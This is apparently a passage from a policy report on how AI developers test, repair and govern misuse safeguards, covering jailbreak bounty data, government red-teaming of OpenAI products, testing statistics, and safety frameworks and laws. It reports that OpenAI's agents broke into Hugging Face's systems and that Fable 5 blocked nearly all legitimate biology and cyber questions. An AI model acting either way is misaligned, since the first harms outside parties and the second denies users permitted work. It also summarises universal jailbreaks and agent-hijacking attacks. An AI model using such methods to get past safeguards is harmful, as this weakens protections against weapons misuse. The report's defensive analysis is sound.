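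Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, oldest = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
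| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the newest design in about 1,700 hours. The design clearly saves computation, but its gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the oldest and newest designs were equally easy to break, the newest would still have at most one of their 14 combined flaws about 15% of the time by chance.

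The two-stage design shows that such results don't rule out a universal jailbreak. Bounty participants found none for it either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Attack methods have improved since then. According to CNAS, UK AISI developed a method in February 2026 that refines attacks automatically using only a model's visible responses. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It found its first jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, and it jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch. These were different models with different safeguards, so the results do not prove that the January design would fail, but they are a good reason to repeat old tests whenever a stronger attack method appears, even if nobody has changed the safeguards.

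### OpenAI's repairs with CAISI and UK AISI

The best-documented example of repeatedly finding vulnerabilities, fixing them and retesting comes from 2025, when two government institutes tested OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what each institute found and how the company responded.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July. An attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. Such a quick fix is probably easier when part of an attack relies on ordinary software flaws.

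UK AISI's work on biological safeguards took longer, beginning in May and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI does not say how long it took to address each one, so the one-day figure applies only to CAISI's two flaws.

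OpenAI gave the institute's testers unusual access. They could use models with some guardrails removed, read the monitoring system's reasoning, and switch off individual safeguards to test the others. This makes repair faster, because a tester can see which layer failed. For example, the testers found product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not have helped, because the material never reached it.

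OpenAI also kept the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found against its monitors, and used them to test later versions. Every developer should do this, because rerunning past attacks shows immediately whether an update has restored an old weakness.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. UK AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off bans for their accounts, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned. The improvement therefore depends partly on how reliably OpenAI enforces its bans.

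OpenAI used a similar process for GPT-5.6 in 2026. Four private companies began testing on 3 June, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. It also used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0% under the same jailbreak, and after further repairs it completed none.

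### How many clean tests are enough

A result of zero is only as strong as the number of tests behind it. Suppose staff try a repaired safeguard 300 times and nothing gets through. If the true success rate of the attack is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest p that still gives the result a 5% chance is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a rough upper limit on the share of attempts a safeguard lets through, so 300 clean tests are compatible with a safeguard that lets through one attempt in 100. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit of about 1.3%.

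A 1% success rate may sound safe, but an attacker can try again. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To reduce this chance to 5%, the developer must lower the success rate to about 0.05%, and confirming a rate that low takes about 5,800 clean tests. Running that many tests is feasible with automated testing but not if experts have to read every answer.

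Account monitoring can achieve some of the same reduction more easily. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 10% chance of succeeding before the ban. With ten accounts, the chance is back to 63%, so this protection depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, which leaves a success rate below 1%. Its protection against persistent attackers therefore depends partly on monitoring.

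These calculations assume independent tests, but real tests are often closely related. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 30 methods with ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a method succeed or fail together. The developer then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to nearly 10%. Testing new methods is therefore much more informative than testing new wordings of the same method.

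### The price of broad blocking

A classifier can make thousands of mistakes a day even if it is very accurate, because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones produces:

- harmful requests blocked: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- harmless requests blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

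Only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful. If a developer banned every user who triggered the classifier, almost all of the banned users would be innocent. Staff also cannot read 50,000 conversations a day, so they need another signal, such as repeated flags on one account, to decide which to examine. That signal is imperfect, since a virologist may trigger a biology classifier every day.

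The average also doesn't show which users are blocked most. In this example, the classifier blocks one harmless request in 200. But if 200,000 of the day's requests concern biology and nearly all the false positives are among them, the classifier blocks about a quarter of all biology requests. Students and doctors would find the model unreliable, even though most users would notice nothing.

Fable 5 had this problem at launch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the model on a general set of tasks, a weaker model answered about 8% of them instead, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. CNAS explains that developers often have to overcorrect to defend against the newest attacks.

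Anthropic introduced its rewritten biology classifier on 7 August 2026, 59 days after Fable 5's launch. The new rules describe harmless uses in much more detail, so the classifier can allow them without also allowing everything that resembles them. In the company's own tests, the change reduced diverted biology requests by 85%.

The benefit went mainly to people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand laboratory results and students learning biology. Healthcare professionals also got more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still diverted requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and promised those researchers a separate route with identity checks.

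The 85% figure does not measure how many harmful requests the new classifier catches. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no catch rate before or after the change. A small fall would be easy to miss and could matter a great deal. If the catch rate fell from 99% to 97%, three times as many harmful requests would get through.

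False positives can also fall because the rules changed. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the newer model's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. Permitting something the classifier used to block reduces complaints without making the classifier more accurate. Allowing these searches may well be right, because defenders need to find vulnerabilities too, but the decision should be based on a new measurement of uplift.

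Several other measures make blocking less disruptive for users. Two-stage classifiers check suspicious requests again before blocking them. In the newest design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system refused only 0.05% of all traffic. At 10 million requests a day, the second stage would examine 550,000 and refuse about 5,000. Developers can also send blocked requests to a weaker model so that the user still gets an answer.

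### How a fix fails

Staff should choose their tests and pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to accept whatever the repaired system achieves, especially near a deadline. They should run the tests on both the classifier alone and the complete product, because a failed repair can look successful in several ways.

**A fix may block the wording of an attack but not the method.** The sign is that reworded versions of the reported prompt succeed much more often than the original. If the original fails in all 50 tries and reworded versions succeed in 20 of 50, the classifier has learned to recognise the original's wording. The people who write the new versions should not have seen the training examples, because they might unconsciously copy them. After deployment, a run of near-misses from different accounts can show that attackers are already searching for a wording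 that works. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

**The fix may weaken another safeguard.** A developer that teaches a model to refuse fewer harmless requests may also teach it to accept a few more harmful ones. In one set of biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless requests, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But the share of severe requests that it answered unsafely rose by about a third, from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, and its monitors may stop many of those answers. Tests of the new attack alone would miss such a change, so staff have to repeat every earlier attack on the old and new versions and compare the results.

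Faults can also appear where the parts of the system connect. During their bounty, Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. They found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a deployment error let through up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after each flag. A test that recorded only the classifier's decisions would have counted those answers as blocked.

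**The fix may block defenders.** This failure hardly affects the overall false-positive rate, because security researchers and biologists send only a small share of all requests. Staff can detect it by testing the fix separately on defenders' ordinary work, such as checking a patch or analysing captured malware, and setting a pass mark for that test. They can also run the new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month, and see which users it would have affected.

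If the developer does neither, it may learn of the problem from its customers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Complaints like this are useful but incomplete, since many people will switch models without explaining why. A defender who switches to a weaker model may also find fewer flaws in the systems they protect.

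**The company may be the only one to have tested its fix.** The sign of this is a published success rate with no outside tester's name, number of attempts or date. The staff who built the fix bring the same blind spots to testing it, and they may also want the problem to be over. The person who reported the jailbreak is a good choice for the first retest, because they understand the method and have an incentive to show that it still works. A second tester who hasn't seen the original report is more likely to try something different.

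Outside testers need enough time and access to produce informative results. An institute that gets one afternoon with the finished product can confirm that the reported prompt no longer works, but it will learn little about related attacks. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair that followed Amazon's report. This is better than testing only the repaired version because comparing the two results shows how much the repair changed. A developer can make these tests more useful to outsiders by publishing how many methods the testers tried, how long they had, and which ones still worked after the repair.

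## What company policies and laws require

After repairing a safeguard and testing the repair, a developer still has to decide whether the remaining weakness is a reason to withhold the model. Most leading developers have published a safety framework that may answer part of this question. It sets capability thresholds and states what the company will do when a model reaches one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic was the first to publish a framework, 11 other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

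These policies and laws can require a company to have a policy, to report incidents, or to stop releasing or offering a model. The first two duties don't oblige the company to withdraw a model, so it can publish an excellent policy and report every incident on time while a dangerous jailbreak still works on its newest model.

### When Anthropic must hold a model back

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, is voluntary. It has four capability thresholds: CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that are in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one for AI that can automate research. For each threshold, Anthropic commits to its own plan and lists, without committing to them, the measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

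At CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, red-teaming and bounties. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably get past the safeguards for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too, but does not guarantee it because attackers keep adapting. The standard in its own plan is also ambiguous, because a classifier could be as robust as the first ones were against the attacks of their time and still fail against the automated attacks that testers now use.

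The firm promises to delay a model are in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research is dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

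- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

A model that has crossed only CB-1 is in neither situation, even if it has a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic could release it without breaking these promises. The company may still hold it back, and says it would strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

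None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so the policy had no test for whether the Amazon finding, which concerned software vulnerabilities, justified suspending Fable 5.

A new jailbreak does not automatically reopen a release decision. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses its safeguards and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Finding a jailbreak does not trigger this requirement, so Anthropic could wait six months to publish its analysis of a jailbreak found just after a report.

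Anthropic can repair the flaw much sooner. In non-binding plans from October 2024, it described a rapid-response procedure that includes adjusting the model's instructions if no patch is ready. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that finds at least as much as all its biology bounty participants together. Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal doesn't require any action after a jailbreak is found.

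### Who decides at Anthropic

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission.

The board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves if a decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This is a sensible check on a developer that chooses its own baseline. However, the rule applies only to Risk Reports, so the board need not see the severity rating that staff assign to a single jailbreak.

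Anthropic must obtain outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an independent researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has a much clearer rule for when to stop. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Its aim is to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

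A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can fully engineer a biological threat by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

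OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

To decide whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI staff write a report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

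The framework doesn't specify how confident the group must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in ailabwatch's newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, argues that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI promises to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't include any. An outsider can't tell from the framework whether a monitor that misses 5% of dangerous conversations has passed.

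OpenAI's written policy covers new jailbreaks better than Anthropic's does. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. A reproduced jailbreak clearly counts as such evidence. But the policy sets no deadline for the review, and the model can stay available in the meantime. OpenAI's advisory group also aims to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so suspending the model is unlikely to be its first choice.

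OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the company's own research. A system monitors models during training and testing. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

### The unfinished rewrite

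In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI suspected that its upcoming model Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and seems not to have published a new version of the framework by early December. It has published parts of its new approach in separate posts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced training runs, and adds that a framework to codify this is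 still in progress.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to employee use, and from there to release. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations made at these points. The 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient. The difference may be only loose wording in a blog post, but outsiders can't be sure which rule OpenAI's staff follow until the company publishes the rewritten framework.

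### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, works much like OpenAI's. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse, the company needs a safety case before general release. A safety case is a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The table compares this framework with the two above.

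| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a hold? | Crossing the threshold for automated research, in two competitive situations | High level without sufficient safeguards; Critical level also restricts development | Reaching a critical capability level without an adequate safety case |
| What counts as sufficient? | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or protections that match competitors' | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case that shows acceptable risk |
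| Does a new jailbreak reopen the decision? | Not automatically | Yes, through a review with no deadline | Possibly, since the company updates the safety case through red-teaming after release |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust if marginal risk is central | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A corporate governance body |
| May a rival's release relax the rule? | Yes, because losing its lead can end the delay | Yes, under published conditions | Partly; Google's 2025 policy let it lower security levels for models no more dangerous than widely available ones |

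Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the company would stop developing a model if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce that risk. If a model gave significant uplift without fully enabling such an attack, Meta would not release it until the company had reduced the risk.

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, used a number in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It would accept a model for deployment if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Outsiders can check a rule like this, which is a real advantage over "sufficiently minimize". The number itself is generous. At a 5% success rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 14 independent attempts.

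### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a much stronger promise. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite of 24 February 2026, replaced this with the conditional promises in the appendix. In April the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

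Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot make the world safe by pausing alone, because less careful developers would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Whether a pause raises or lowers total risk depends partly on whether the company's users switch to its rivals. Suppose three companies each serve a third of all users. The careful company's model causes one unit of risk a month, and the other two cause three units each, for a total of seven. If the careful company pauses and its users divide evenly between the rivals, each rival's risk rises to 4.5 units and the total to nine. If those users wait instead, the total falls to six.

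Withholding a model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from a rival's model, so the case for a hold is strongest when a jailbreak gives attackers much more help than they could get elsewhere. Anthropic's argument concerns long pauses in development, whereas a hold of a few weeks while staff retrain a classifier is unlikely to make a company lose its place in the industry.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the person who led the rewrite, adds that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post acknowledges that many readers still thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. It also claims that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's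 safety work.

This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a contract, but it doesn't answer the objection that people rely on a safety promise to hold when keeping it becomes expensive, which is most likely to happen under strong competition. Under the new text, Anthropic judges whether it has a significant lead, and can end a delay by concluding that it doesn't. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's newsletter response from December 2026, argues more broadly that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race as well by trying to lead the industry in order to improve it, and that the safety standard it sets for them is still "woefully inadequate".

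In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects a general halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

But on the day he published that essay, 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. According to the article, Amodei called the delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular safety problem. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares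 jumped on the news.

The episode shows that a company can pause even when no rule forces it to. It also weakens the assumption that investors will always punish a pause, although one day's share price is weak evidence. It is much harder to predict whether Anthropic would pause while a rival was overtaking it, which is the situation where the old promise was most valuable.

### What California and New York require

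California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must write, publish and follow a framework that covers how they assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, and review those measures when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

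Under SB 53, a company chooses what its framework contains and then has a legal duty to do what it promised, whether that is to "review" its safeguards after a jailbreak or to suspend the model within a day. The law can therefore make a voluntary promise to suspend a model binding, but it doesn't require anyone to make that promise, and it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

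Companies can also keep their best-known policies apart from the documents they write to comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California's act and the EU's rules. It describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise explains in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. The compliance document is therefore the first place to look for promises California can enforce, though a court might decide that the other policy counts too.

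SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them. Suppose a company announces that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, and its staff reproduce one the next day. Repeating the announcement could then break the law, even though the company may have no duty to report the finding.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The prohibition would have given officials a direct legal basis for challenging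 the release of a model with a known, severe jailbreak. But developers would have had to guess which risks counted as unreasonable, since methods for measuring uplift were not yet good enough to settle the question.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which Attorney General Rob Bonta called one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The case is about what OpenAI's agents did, so it may not settle how a court would treat a company that didn't fix a reported jailbreak.

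### What the European Union requires

Under the EU AI Act, a regulator can order a company to withdraw a model. The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, test the models against attacks, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It may first discuss the matter with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. A provider that ignores such a measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the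 maximum would be €1.2 billion, which is far more likely to influence a release decision than California's $1 million.

The Commission could learn of a jailbreak even if the developer doesn't report it. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then carry out its own evaluation of the model. A universal jailbreak would be strong evidence for such an alert if an institute had reproduced it and shown that it gives high uplift.

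Most developers plan to comply through a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a company decides in advance which systemic risks it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. If they stop being acceptable, the company must reduce them, and where necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

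Signatories must also update their report on a model if they have reason to believe the case for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. Suppose a company accepted a biology risk because testers had found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. If somebody then finds one, the company has lost a central part of its argument and should reopen the decision. This is the clearest such duty in these texts, though the company still decides how much risk to accept.

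### Whether a jailbreak is a reportable incident

Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about biological weapons. The developer's staff reproduce it in 18 of 20 tries, and experts confirm that the answers are correct and dangerous. Nobody is known to have used it for harm.

The jailbreak in the example is probably not a "critical safety incident" under California law. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and deaths or injuries resulting from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. In the example, a person deceived the model and no one has been hurt. The jailbreak also falls outside the EU's definition of a "serious incident", which must lead, directly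 or indirectly, to harm such as death, damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The 2025 version of New York's bill had a wider definition, which included any critical failure of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. A universal jailbreak might well have qualified. Under California's approach, companies in most cases have to report only after harm occurs, so a regulator may first learn of a severe jailbreak from the news.

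The gap is hard to justify given the rules on stolen models. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it. Yet in its May 2025 update, Anthropic judged that large numbers of people were more likely to gain access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. If that is right, the stricter reporting rule covers the less likely route. Theft does deserve urgent attention, because a thief keeps the weights permanently, whereas a developer can repair a jailbreak. But because jailbreaks can be repaired, reporting them early is also useful, since officials could warn other companies whose models share the flaw.

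There are good reasons not to require developers to report every jailbreak. Researchers find them constantly, most give little uplift, and a government database of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Developers could be required to report only jailbreaks that staff have reproduced and that rate in the top two levels of a common severity scale. The reports would go confidentially to a testing body such as CAISI or UK AISI. Because developers would be rating jailbreaks of their own models, the testing body would need the right to check a sample of the ratings.

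This table separates the duties for the texts that matter most.

| Text | Have a policy | Report an incident | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | No general duty to tell outsiders | Only highly capable models, in two competitive situations |
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | No general duty to tell outsiders | Yes, before release at High and during development at Critical |
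| California's SB 53 | Yes, and follow it | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only if the company's own framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours | No general duty |
| EU AI Act | Must assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, without undue delay | If the Commission orders it |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes | Yes, within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |

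### Proposals for a federal law

In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a commitment by companies to police themselves. ITPro reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations deep access to its models and internal systems, which OpenAI attributes partly to its promises under the accord. The evaluators will examine, among other things, whether models work against their developers and whether monitoring would detect it. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI's announcement does not give them power to block a release.

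Amodei wants Congress to go further. His November essay outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Scripps News reports that he wants the assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, and government agencies or third parties to carry out mandatory testing. He also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules, according to thezvi.

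Mandatory testing would help with jailbreaks, since a developer could no longer choose whether outsiders examine its safeguards before release, but its value would depend on what happens after a failed test. If the law only required companies to publish the result, a developer under commercial pressure could do so and release the model the same day. A stronger law would specify which official can order a hold, what evidence that official needs, and under what conditions the hold is lifted. When the US government wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June, it used export controls, which are designed to keep technology from foreigners and include no test for how dangerous a jailbreak is.

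## Deciding whether to release a model with known weaknesses

Company policies and laws leave most release decisions to the developer's judgement, and the model in question can usually be jailbroken. UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch. If developers could release a model only when their testing found no jailbreak, those that tested thoroughly could release nothing, and a developer could probably pass by having inexperienced staff test for an afternoon.

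### Criteria that allow for flaws

A workable condition limits the damage that flaws can do, including flaws that nobody has found yet. Five criteria cover most of this.

| Criterion | Useful evidence | Reason to hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the worst open flaw | Its rating and the scores behind the rating | A reproduced universal jailbreak gives high uplift and has no fix |
| Effort needed to find the next flaw | Hours or money that skilled testers spent, using the strongest known methods | Testers keep finding new universal jailbreaks within hours |
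| Speed of detection and repair | Times from real incidents or rehearsals | An attacker could finish before the repair |
| Uplift if the safeguards fail | Tests of the model without safeguards | The model far exceeds what attackers can already get |
| Retesting of the fix | Outside results on the version that customers will use | Only the developer has tested that version |

The amount of uplift a model provides determines how strict the other criteria should be, and it can change quickly between models. *Zero Energy* is UK AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 uninterrupted runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error started both Astra models further inside the network than the institute intended, so the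 test doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. Even so, safeguards that were adequate for GPT-5.6 may be too weak for Astra.

Developers who repair a model close to launch can easily fail the retesting criterion. The technology site The Decoder reports that UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

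Search effort and repair speed together determine how often attackers have a working jailbreak:

share of time exposed = repair time ÷ (repair time + time until the next jailbreak)

If each repair takes three days and a new jailbreak appears 27 days after the repair, the model is exposed 10% of the time. Doubling the time it takes to find a jailbreak reduces this to about 5%, and cutting the repair time to one day reduces it to under 4%. A developer with moderately strong safeguards and very fast repairs may therefore do better than one with stronger safeguards and slow repairs. But exposure begins when an attacker first has the jailbreak, which may be weeks before the developer hears of it.

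### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine this evidence in a safety case. Its central idea is that safeguards slow attackers down, and that many attackers will give up if an attack takes too long. The paper considers a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends at least two weeks on an attack. The developer estimates the risk in four steps.

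1. **Write the requests.** Experts list harmful requests that represent one path to a disaster.
2. **Time the red team.** Testers try to get the guarded model to fulfil the requests, and staff record how many each tester completes over time. The testers should be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for. The developer should pay them well for success, and they should own no shares in the company.
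3. **Add the cost of bans.** Banning testers would interrupt the experiment, so staff tell them when a ban would have occurred and add the time an attacker would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time.
4. **Estimate the harm.** Staff combine these times with estimates of how many people attempt such attacks and how long they persist.

The last step uses this formula:

annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

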